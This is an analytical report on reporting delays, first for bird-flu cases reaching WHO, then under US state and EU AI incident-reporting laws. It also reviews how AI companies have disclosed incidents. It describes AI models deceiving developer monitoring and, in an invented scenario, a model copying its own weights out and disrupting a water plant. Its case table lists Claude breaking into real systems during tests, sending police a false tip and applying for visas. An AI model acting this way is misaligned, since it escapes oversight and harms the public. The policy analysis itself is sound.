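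Omi's half was counted from detection, so the comparison is not exact. In Sylhet, detection arguably came only with the laboratory result, since the doctors thought they were treating measles. Notification came three days after that result. If Omi's figure was roughly right, the step from detection to notification has become much faster. The longest delays in 2026 came before detection, while nobody knew there was anything to report.

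The later cases have less precise dates. A nine-month-old girl in Phnom Penh fell ill on 30 June, and WHO listed her case in the week of 10 to 16 July. According to WHO's *Avian Influenza Weekly Update Number 1053* (2026), these dates show when WHO posted a case to its Event Information Site, not when it was notified. WHO was therefore notified at most 16 days after she fell ill.

The same probably applies to a man who travelled from Viet Nam to China in November. He developed symptoms on 1 November, and health screeners found him at the border the next day. WHO listed the case between 13 and 19 November, according to the text that Avian Flu Diary reproduces. A Chinese laboratory found H5N1 in the border sample, but later samples taken in Viet Nam were negative.

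The United States has left WHO but still notifies it of H5N1 cases. It sent its first notification of the autumn on 16 October. Avian Flu Diary's *Texas & Washington Report More H5N1 in Dairy Cows* (2026) quotes an announcement that the first case in Washington State was detected on 12 October, four days earlier. A second dairy worker there fell ill in late October and died on 1 November, and WHO had been notified of all three Washington cases by 4 November.

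A prompt report may still contain little information. On 25 November, Oregon's health authority reported the state's second case of the autumn. Six days later, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control noted that the authorities had released no further epidemiological details (Avian Flu Diary, *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment*, 2026). Without the date of onset or the likely source of infection, other countries cannot tell how old the case is or whether it belongs to a cluster.

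### Long delays after confirmation

The pattern is different for some other animal flu viruses that infected people in the same months. WHO must hear of these too. In the table, a "variant" is a flu virus from pigs that has infected a person, and the figures are again in days:

| Virus and country | Onset to confirmation | Confirmation to notification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H10N3, China | 16 | 26 | 42 |
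| H3N2 variant, Brazil | up to 30 | at least 117 | 147 |
| H1N2 variant, China | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| H9N2, Italy | about 65 | 0 | about 65 |

China's H10N3 patient was a 34-year-old man in Guangdong with severe pneumonia. The national influenza centre confirmed the virus on 14 January, and China notified WHO on 9 February. Brazil's patient, a boy, fell ill on 1 September 2025. A state laboratory found signs of a pig virus on 12 September, and the genetic sequence was in GISAID, the main international database for flu viruses, on 1 October. Brazil notified WHO on 26 January 2026, almost four months after scientists using the database could have found the virus.

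Italy reported its case quickly, but the patient had been ill for about two months before seeking care there. The cough began in Senegal in mid-January, and the patient sought care in Italy only in mid-March. Italian laboratories identified the virus within days, and Italy notified WHO on the day they confirmed the full subtype.

Slow laboratories can't fully explain China's delays, because its reporting times vary too much. China reported the H1N2 variant one day after confirmation, and a case of H5N6, an often fatal relative of H5N1, 13 days after onset. But a child with an H1N1 variant fell ill on 30 January, and China didn't notify WHO until 20 March, about seven weeks later. The H10N3 notification came on the same day as the first of four H9N2 notifications, and the H1N1 notification came on the same day as the last, so officials may be sending less urgent cases in batches.

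Most of the delay in H5N1 cases now seems to come before confirmation, but this is not true of animal flu in general. Officials may pay more attention to H5N1, in which case the quick H5N1 reports are a poor guide to how fast governments would report a less notorious virus. A virus related to pig flu viruses caused the 2009 pandemic, and the longest delay after confirmation in this table is for a pig virus.

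### The cases nobody finds

All of these delays come from a small and unusual group of patients. Countries outside the United States reported only 12 human H5N1 infections between 4 August 2025 and 10 June 2026, according to CDC's *Global Summary of Human Cases of H5N1 Bird Flu* (2026). Eight were in Cambodia, three in Bangladesh and one in India, so a typical delay calculated from them would mostly reflect delays in Cambodia.

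A larger problem is that delays can be measured only for infections that someone eventually finds. Standard rapid flu tests cannot distinguish bird flu from seasonal flu, and a nose or throat swab can miss an infection deep in the lungs. In November 2025, these limits delayed the diagnosis of the first known human H5N5 infection, in a Washington State patient who later died. Avian Flu Diary's *Washington State* (2026) describes that case and an earlier one in Missouri, where a patient left hospital before learning that the illness was bird flu. Many people with mild symptoms never see a doctor. In China, hospitals often prioritize children when testing for new flu viruses, so adult cases are more likely to go unnoticed, according to Avian Flu Diary's *One Health* (2026).

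Suppose ten people catch the virus and laboratories detect three of them, whose cases reach WHO after 7, 19 and 27 days. The median delay for the three reported cases is 19 days, but the ten infections as a whole have no median delay because most of them never reach WHO.

Better surveillance can make a country look slower, because only detected cases can count as late reports. Without its hospital sampling programme, Bangladesh would probably have recorded the Sylhet child as a measles patient, and the 27-day delay would not appear in any statistics.

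### The 7-1-7 target

Health ministries increasingly measure themselves against the 7-1-7 target, which is to detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one day of detection, and complete the early response within seven days of notification. Frieden and colleagues proposed the target in 2021, and WHO included it in its general programme of work in 2025, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, a study of Thailand.

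For a disease that is not normally present, emergence is the day the first patient's symptoms began. Detection is the day anyone first records the event. Notification means telling a public health authority responsible for action. That authority is usually in the same country, so a ministry can meet the one-day target before WHO knows about the event. The early response consists of seven actions, such as sending an investigation team, starting countermeasures in the community and informing the public. Laboratory confirmation is also one of the seven, so meeting the target means reporting an outbreak while people still only suspect what it is.

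A country that just meets all three limits completes these actions 15 days after the first symptoms. In Longini's simulations, the measures still worked when they began 21 days after the first symptoms, so meeting the target would leave six days to spare if the virus had a low enough R0.

*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first multi-country results, from 41 health events of many kinds in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics* (Mom, Seng and colleagues, 2026) applied the same target in Cambodia from January 2023 to July 2025, and 25 of the events timed were H5N1.

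| Target | Five countries, 41 events | Cambodia, 25 H5N1 events |
|---|---|---|
| Detected within 7 days | 54% | 60% |
| Notified within 1 day | 71% | 84% |
| Early response complete within 7 days | 49% | 88% |
| All three | 27% | 48% |

In both studies, detection took much longer than notification. The median time to detection was six days in the five countries and 6.5 days for H5N1 in Cambodia, while the median time to notification was less than a day in both. None of the 25 H5N1 events took more than 12 days to detect or more than three days to notify. The studies cover more events than the 2026 cases and show the same pattern. The Cambodian department that receives these notifications is also the country's official contact point for WHO, so notifying WHO should take little additional time.

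The true delays may be longer. Mom and colleagues had timing data for only 58 of the 134 events that Cambodia recorded, and poorly documented events may well have been slow too. Bochner and colleagues let each country choose events that represented its main risks and had data available, so their percentages are not national averages.

The two teams also looked at what caused delays. In the five countries, the most common obstacle to detection was health workers not suspecting the disease (12 of 41 obstacles). Across all the events reviewed in Cambodia, the most common was patients seeking care late (24 of 86), followed by private health workers not suspecting the disease (19) and villagers not reporting sick or dead poultry (15). A stricter deadline for ministries would not address any of these obstacles, because they all occur before the ministry hears of the case.

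A quick notification also doesn't guarantee a quick response. On 25 January 2023, fishermen in Guatemala told a regional epidemiologist about 11 sick pelicans, and the national authorities knew the next day. Bastani, Bailey Leonardo and colleagues (2025) found in *Bottleneck and enabler evaluation of avian influenza health event* that the early response then took 34 days. A private laboratory identified an H5 virus on 28 January, but Guatemala had to send samples to the United States to confirm H5N1, which took until 6 February. The main delay was in holding a meeting between health officials and local people about possible human infections, which did not happen until about 1 March. No human caught the virus, so the delay did no known harm.

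### Sharing genetic sequences

WHO can learn of a human bird flu case from a notification, but scientists need the virus's genetic sequence to see whether it has mutations that might help it spread or resist drugs, and whether distant cases are related. They usually share sequences through GISAID.

H5N1 reporting has often been very slow. Sarah Otto and Sean Edgerton of the University of British Columbia analysed about 19,000 samples that 28 countries uploaded between 2021 and 2024. The average time from collection to upload was 228 days, according to the Prince George Citizen, almost eleven times a three-week containment window. The Netherlands and the Czech Republic shared results within a month. Canada took the longest, at 618 days, according to UBC Science's *Canada slowest in reporting bird flu at 618 days* (2025).

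Those samples came from wildlife, where one dead bird among thousands may seem unimportant, but laboratories are also slow to share sequences from ordinary human flu. *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy* reports that sequences of seasonal H3N2 viruses collected in 2019 took an average of 98 days to be shared, with a median of 74. Only 11% were shared within four weeks.

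Sequences from people with bird flu can appear much sooner. Bangladesh submitted the Chattogram child's virus to GISAID on 19 February, 12 days after the positive test. The first Washington State sequence from October 2026 was public within about 12 days of detection, and it closely matched recent samples from Idaho and Utah.

Australia was even faster in 2024 in reporting the case of a girl who had fallen ill after visiting Kolkata. It confirmed her infection on 18 May, then informed WHO and published the virus's sequence on 22 May, according to Science Chronicle (2025). But she had gone into hospital on 2 March, 11 weeks before the confirmation. In an Indian child's case, by contrast, outsiders learned which branch of H5N1 was involved only when a journal published a paper about it.

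Slow sharing need not delay the first response, because the country that holds the sample can act on its own results. But it makes it harder for everyone else to recognise that two cases are related. In 2009, laboratories linked the Californian cases to the outbreaks in Mexico within about a week. With a 228-day delay, they would not have made that link until December.

### Reporting outbreaks in animals

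Most people with H5N1 catch it from animals, so an animal outbreak can alert health workers early to possible human cases. In Washington State, federal officials announced the first infected dairy herd on 8 October 2026, about a week before the first human case became public. The Cambodian boy whose case reached WHO within three days was tested early because of dead poultry.

Governments report animal outbreaks to the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH). *Factors influencing the timeliness of reporting highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreaks* (Vercher, Pleydell and colleagues, 2026) covers 12,166 outbreaks in birds in 32 European countries from 2006 to 2023. The median time from the suspected start of an outbreak to its appearance in WOAH's database was 10 days, and 74% of outbreaks were still unreported after a week. A tenth took more than 45 days, and one took 604 days.

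The rules allow part of this delay. A country must report an exceptional event, such as the arrival of a new strain, within 24 hours of laboratory confirmation, but it can report later outbreaks from the same event in weekly updates. Of the 590 outbreaks first reported as exceptional events, countries reported only 44.9% on the day of confirmation. Many of the others may still have met the deadline, because the database records dates but not times, and a report made the next morning can fall within 24 hours.

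Some countries reported up to eight times faster than others. Countries with higher incomes per person tended to be faster, while those with more stable politics and less corruption tended to be slower. The slower reporting resembles the puzzling result about civil liberties in Tsai's study. One possible reason is that well-run veterinary services record the first suspicion earlier, which makes the measured delay longer. Vercher and colleagues did not test this, and they called for better information on how surveillance works locally.

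Officials were far less likely to file reports on weekends and most likely to file them on Fridays. The chance that they would report an outbreak on a given day rose until about day 11 and then fell, so an outbreak not reported in the first couple of weeks could easily go unreported for months.

Reporting also took about twice as long when a country had recently had many outbreaks as when it had few. The rules on weekly updates explain some of this, but the effect remained after the researchers controlled for them. Overworked staff are a likely cause. A new human cluster would no doubt get priority over another infected poultry farm, but if the same few people handle every sample and form, reports may slow down just as the virus begins to spread faster.

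## How soon does the law require AI incidents to be reported?

California gives AI developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. EU limits range from two to 15 days, though the EU has postponed many of them until December 2027 or later. In all three states, however, most kinds of incident become reportable only once they have caused actual harm, usually a death or an injury, so a developer can know about a dangerous failure for weeks before any deadline starts.

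| Rule | Trigger | Time allowed | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | State emergency agency and Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
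| All three states, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Developer discovers the risk | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority | Same dates |
| EU Code of Practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | Developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office | August 2025 |
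| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Provider becomes aware of the serious incident | 2 days for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | National authority or the AI Office | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

### Three state laws with one definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cal OES, the state emergency office that receives the reports. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures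 Act*.

Illinois's duty to report AI incidents begins on 1 January 2027, which LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) gives as the Act's effective date. The reporting section has no starting date of its own, so it takes effect with the Act. Many of the Act's other duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

All three laws put the duty to report on a "frontier developer", a company of any size that trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A hospital or bank that uses the model has no such duty, even if its staff are the first to notice a problem. It may report voluntarily, and California already has an online form for the public and developers, according to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

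The states also share a definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
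- A model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count as damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

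The laws don't define "loss of control", though that phrase may decide whether an incident with only one or two victims has to be reported at all. It is also unclear how much harm must occur for a catastrophic risk to count as having materialised. Suppose a model helps someone release a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds, but the wind changes and only three people fall ill. One lawyer would tell the developer to report the incident, because the danger was real and people were hurt. Another could argue that the risk had not materialised, because no catastrophe occurred.

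### Discovery or reasonable belief?

In California, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, but SB 53 doesn't define discovery. An engineer who sees strange network traffic may not yet have discovered the incident that caused it. A developer could argue that the 15 days start only when its investigators reach a conclusion. If that is right, a slow investigation postpones the deadline without penalty.

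New York and Illinois largely remove this excuse. The Illinois General Assembly started the 72 hours when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The deadline therefore depends on what the company knew, and the company can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. In New York, the period starts when the developer learns such facts or determines that an incident has occurred. A developer might claim the right to use whichever comes later, but then the reasonable-belief trigger would rarely have any effect, and it was meant to have one. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists that trigger among the protections that go beyond California's.

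Even so, a developer that doesn't look for incidents will learn few facts about them, and none of the three laws starts a deadline because a company should have noticed something. The laws also don't specify whose knowledge counts, so it is unclear whether a junior engineer's well-founded belief would be treated as the company's. The main safeguard is indirect. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them for not following it. In Illinois that duty begins in 2028, a year after the reporting duty.

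The report shouldn't take long to write, because it only has to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description. The developer may amend the report if it learns more later, but it doesn't have to, so the regulator could be left with only the developer's initial understanding of what happened.

The 24-hour rule applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. On the plain wording, a loss of control becomes a critical safety incident only when it causes death or injury. If a developer loses control of a model through a simple configuration error and expects it to hurt someone tomorrow, the developer has no duty to warn anyone until it does. The rule is therefore useful mainly when someone has already been hurt and more people are in danger, or when the model has deceived the developer.

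### The EU's two reporting duties

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One victim is enough, and the definition doesn't require a loss of control. If a patient died after following a chatbot's wrong medical advice, the death could be a serious incident in the EU, but it would probably not be a critical safety incident in any of the three states.

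Article 73 applies this definition to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must report immediately once it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The 15 days are an outer limit, which drops to ten days for a death and two days for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. Providers may send an incomplete first report. During their investigation, they must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes.

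These reporting rules don't bind anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed them. The amendments came into force on 27 July, according to Forkast. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery or toys. Pinsent Masons includes incident reporting among the delayed duties. None of the eight changes Orrick describes alters the number of days Article 73 allows for reporting.

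The delay will last longer for some systems. If a company puts a stand-alone system on the market before December 2027, the high-risk requirements apply only if the company substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. So a serious incident in 2029 might not have to be reported under Article 73 if it involved an unmodified system from 2027.

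One reason for the postponement was that many of the authorities meant to receive the reports were not yet in place. Forkast reports that only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their supervisory authorities in June 2026. The amendments also make the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, the recipient when the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

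The other EU duty, in Article 55 of the AI Act, has been in force since August 2025. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so it also covers some smaller models.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets specific deadlines for the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay". The Commission published the code in July 2025, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories promise to send an initial report within two to 15 days of becoming aware that their model was involved, even if they only have a reasonable suspicion that it caused the harm. They also promise updates at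 least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Companies that haven't signed must still report without undue delay but have no fixed deadline.

As of early December 2026, then, the only fixed deadlines that apply to AI developers under these rules are California's and the Code's.

### One incident, five answers

Suppose it is 2028 and all the rules are in force, at least for stand-alone systems. A large developer that has signed the Code sells an AI agent, built on its own frontier model, that helps run water-treatment plants. On day 0 an engineer sees odd network traffic and suspects that the model has copied its own weights to an outside server. On day 10 investigators confirm it. On day 20 the copy interferes with the controls at a plant and a worker is seriously injured. The plant is running again within the hour, and the developer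 learns of the injury the same day.

The reporting deadline depends on how the copy got out. In one version, someone had set the model's permissions wrongly and the model hid nothing. In the other, the model deceived the developer's monitoring in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The table gives the last lawful day for a first report, leaving aside the 24-hour rule. It assumes that the engineer had only a hunch on day 0, so neither a reasonable belief nor a discovery was possible before day 10.

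| Rule | Escape through a permissions error | Escape through deception |
|---|---|---|
| California | Day 35 | Day 25 |
| New York | Day 23 | Day 13 |
| Illinois | Day 23 | Day 13 |
| EU Code of Practice | Day 15 | Day 15 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Day 35 | Day 35 |

With the permissions error, the states' reporting periods start on day 20, because there is no critical safety incident until the worker is hurt. The developer then has 15 days to report to California and three days for the other two states. By day 20, it has known for ten days that a copy of its model is loose, but none of the three states has been entitled to a report. With deception, the incident qualifies without an injury, so the reporting periods start on day 10.

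The Code sets the earliest deadline in the first version, even though it allows five days and New York allows three. It counts the escape of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach whether or not anyone is hurt, so the five days start at confirmation. Under Article 73, as in California, the duty to report begins only when someone is injured. Article 73's outer limit is day 35, but the provider already knows on day 20 what caused the injury, so its duty to report "immediately" should bring the report forward by many days.

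If the evidence on day 0 had been strong enough for a reasonable belief, New York and Illinois would have required a report of the deceptive escape by day 3, and the Code would have required a report of either escape by day 5. So under the same 72-hour rule, the deadline can fall on day 3, day 13 or day 23. That 20-day range is larger than the 12-day difference between New York's limit and California's.

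The 24-hour rule could shorten some of these times. If the copy were still active after the first injury and likely to hurt others, the developer would have to warn a suitable authority by day 21 in all three states. In a case involving deception, the developer would have to give that warning within a day of recognising an imminent danger, even if no one had yet been injured.

In the invented incident, California's reporting deadline falls on day 35. That wait is longer than the 27 days the Sylhet child's bird flu case took to reach WHO, even though that infection went undetected for most of the delay. The developer could have the full explanation on day 10 and still have 25 days left to report.

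### What nobody has to report

The examples below include the hospital attack and the deleted records described at the start of this report. They assume a frontier model whose developer has signed the Code.

| Event | The three states | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Within 5 days |
| A criminal uses a model to lock a hospital's files and a patient dies | Probably not reportable | Within 10 days, or 2 if the disruption is irreversible |
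| An agent deletes customer records that nobody asked it to touch | Not reportable in ordinary cases | Within 15 days if it seriously harms property |
| Staff cut off a user who was getting expert help with a biological weapon | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| A model deceives its developer's monitoring during ordinary work | Reportable if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Reportable only if it leads to serious harm or a serious breach |
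| A model does the same in a test designed to provoke it | Not reportable | Not reportable |

The state definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, but in the hospital case a criminal is directing the work. If the criminal stays in charge, the attack falls outside that part of the definition, even if it causes more than $1 billion in damage. The developer might have to report the attack if the criminal only chose a target and left the rest to the model, but deciding how much oversight is "meaningful" could take longer than 72 hours.

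Stolen weights are another large gap. Anyone with a copy can run the model outside the developer's control, and the developer can't recall the copy. Under the state laws, the theft becomes reportable only when it results in death or injury, which may happen months later or in a way that nobody can trace to the theft. The California Legislature evidently considered a wider rule, because SB 53's whistleblower section also counts thefts that cause property damage as critical safety incidents. That definition helps determine which employees are protected but doesn't change what the company must report.

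None of these rules requires developers to report most near misses. The exception in the states is a deceptive model, which developers must report even if it has hurt no one. Under the Code, signatories describe related near misses when they report a serious incident, but a near miss alone doesn't require a report. The bioweapon case in the table might be the most valuable warning a government could get, but no rule here requires the developer to report it.

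The state laws require companies to report some failures found before release. They cover models used only inside a company, and the reporting forms in California, New York and Illinois must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. A company must therefore report a model that deceives its developer during everyday internal work, even if no customer has used it yet. They don't require reports of behaviour in a test designed to provoke it, or of ordinary failures that staff catch before anyone is hurt. Article 73 covers only systems already on the market.

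Some of this information may reach the states by a slower route. Large developers must send each state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A worrying test result might appear in a summary, but it could be three months old by then, and the companies decide what to assess.

Models below the thresholds are exempt too. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with smaller models but don't require it. WHO requires governments to report every human case of a new flu subtype. The closest equivalents for AI are the requirements to report a deceptive model under the state laws and escaped or stolen weights under the Code.

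### After the report arrives

All frontier developers must report, but under these laws the states can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million for failing to do so. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share.

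The EU's penalties are much heavier. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are for breaching the AI Act itself, so missing one of the Code's deadlines would matter mainly as evidence of undue delay. Under the Act, member states set the penalties for breaching Article 73.

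All three states keep incident reports confidential by exempting them from public-records laws. The California Legislature reasoned that publishing the details could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The public instead gets a yearly summary that combines the incidents and omits names. California must produce its first on 1 January 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois by 1 January 2029. An incident that a developer reports to Illinois in January 2027 could stay out of public view for almost two years. If a year has only one or two incidents, officials may struggle to describe them usefully without identifying the company.

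Passing the reports to other authorities is optional. California and Illinois officials may send them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. Under the New York State Senate's text, the considerations are more practical: how severe the incident is, whether the danger continues and whether other bodies need to coordinate. Officials must also consider informing the state's attorney general.

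None of the three laws requires the office to warn other AI developers or possible victims. This is a serious weakness for incidents like the hospital attack, where the criminal may already have moved to another company's model. The laws also set no deadline for officials to read a report and give them no power to order the developer to act on it. New York could fix part of this without new legislation, because its office is allowed to write rules on plans for sharing information and on what developers must supply after an incident.

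Article 73 is stricter with national authorities, which must notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately and take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the company's report. From December 2027, the EU will therefore have deadlines for regulators as well as companies, whereas the American states have them only for companies.

### Could Congress override the state deadlines?

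Congress is considering several proposals that could replace or suspend the state rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the override as covering state laws related to AI development. These could easily include laws that require companies training frontier models to report incidents. If Congress passed the draft early in 2027, New York's and Illinois's deadlines might lapse within months of taking effect.

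Senators were working on a separate bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, a power the laws above don't give any state. It too would override state AI laws.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is also before the House. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes it as a possible first comprehensive federal framework for the most advanced models. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, including one that would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. None had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The state deadlines still apply for now.

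If a federal override of state law came with its own reporting duty, that duty would cover the whole country and could give companies one deadline and one recipient. Without such a duty, an override would leave American developers with no general legal deadline for telling any government about a critical safety incident, except where the EU's rules apply to them. SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law that overrides it. It also gives way where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract might already prevent a developer from reporting an incident to the state.

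The states have prepared for a milder outcome, in which a federal reporting rule exists alongside theirs. Each state lets a developer follow a designated federal rule instead of its own if the federal reporting requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. A federal deadline of 15 days would presumably satisfy California but not New York or Illinois. Illinois would also require independent audits.

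California and Illinois would accept a federal reporting rule in place of their own even if it didn't require companies to report to the state. Their emergency offices might then learn of an incident only if federal officials chose to tell them. New York avoided this by requiring developers to send its office a copy of any federal report at the same time.

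## How long have AI companies taken to tell the authorities?

Anthropic has told authorities about several incidents within roughly two weeks of discovering them. OpenAI took about eight months to tell Canadian police about a user it had banned over violent activity, and by then the user had killed eight people. When AI models misbehaved during tests, most of the delay came before anyone at the company noticed, just as most of the delay in recent H5N1 cases came before a laboratory found the virus.

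| Case | Onset | Detection | Company's decision | Authority told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker reads OpenAI's internal messages | Early 2023 | Not public | By April 2023: tell staff, not police | Not told as of July 2024 | July 2024, by the press |
| ChatGPT user attacks a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada | 10 February 2026 | June 2025 (warning signs) | June 2025: ban the account, don't tell police | After the attack, exact date not public | February 2026, by the press |
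| Hackers use Claude against about 30 organisations | Not public | Mid-September 2025 | Ban accounts as staff find them | Within about ten days, exact date not public | November 2025 |
| Claude breaks into real systems during security tests | April 2026 (earliest) | 23 July 2026 | 23 July: stop the tests | Not public (victims told from 27 July) | 30 July 2026 |
| Claude sends police a false murder tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | Not public | 7 or 8 October 2026 | 9 October 2026 |
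| Claude applies for US visas | May and August 2026 | Late September 2026 | Not public | 8 October 2026 | 9 October 2026 |

### Deciding whether to tell the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The company banned the account and considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but decided the case did not meet its threshold. The Republic reported that this threshold was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that OpenAI said it had found no credible or imminent planning. On 10 February 2026 the user, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the attack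 (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*).

The delay came almost entirely from one decision. Staff had already noticed the account and read the chats. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police after the user described scenes of gun violence over several days, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*. Some wanted to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson is a law firm that represents people suing OpenAI, so it has an interest in presenting the decision as a bad one.

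OpenAI also defended a high threshold, telling the Globe and Mail that referring users to the police too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. A high threshold could well be justified if few banned users are dangerous. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts a year for violent content, and two of those users would go on to attack someone. If it reports all 1,000, police will investigate 998 people who were never going to hurt anyone. The argument is weaker for an account that stood out from the rest, and the debate among a dozen employees suggests that this one did, though they may have had similar debates about accounts that led to no violence.

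OpenAI said on 26 February 2026 that, under recent changes to its policy, it would have flagged the messages to police, according to *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). It also promised further steps to satisfy the federal government, whose ministers had called a meeting with its executives that week "disappointing". The same week, it emerged that the attacker had a second account (*Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*), so banning the first may not have stopped the attacker from using ChatGPT.

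Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026). The survivors argue that OpenAI should have told the police when it closed the account. The timeline cannot show whether a call in June would have prevented the attack.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from staff discussions. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and that no customer data had been taken.

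In both cases, the company judged how dangerous a stranger was using only the information it had. Police may know more, such as earlier complaints about the same person or a similar break-in at another company. WHO wants reports of single H5N1 cases for much the same reason. Unlike a report to WHO, however, a call to the police can send armed officers to a teenager's home, so a company has a better reason to hesitate before calling the police than before telling a regulator.

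### Telling officials before the public

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers were using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins had succeeded. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, notified victims and worked with the authorities, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November.

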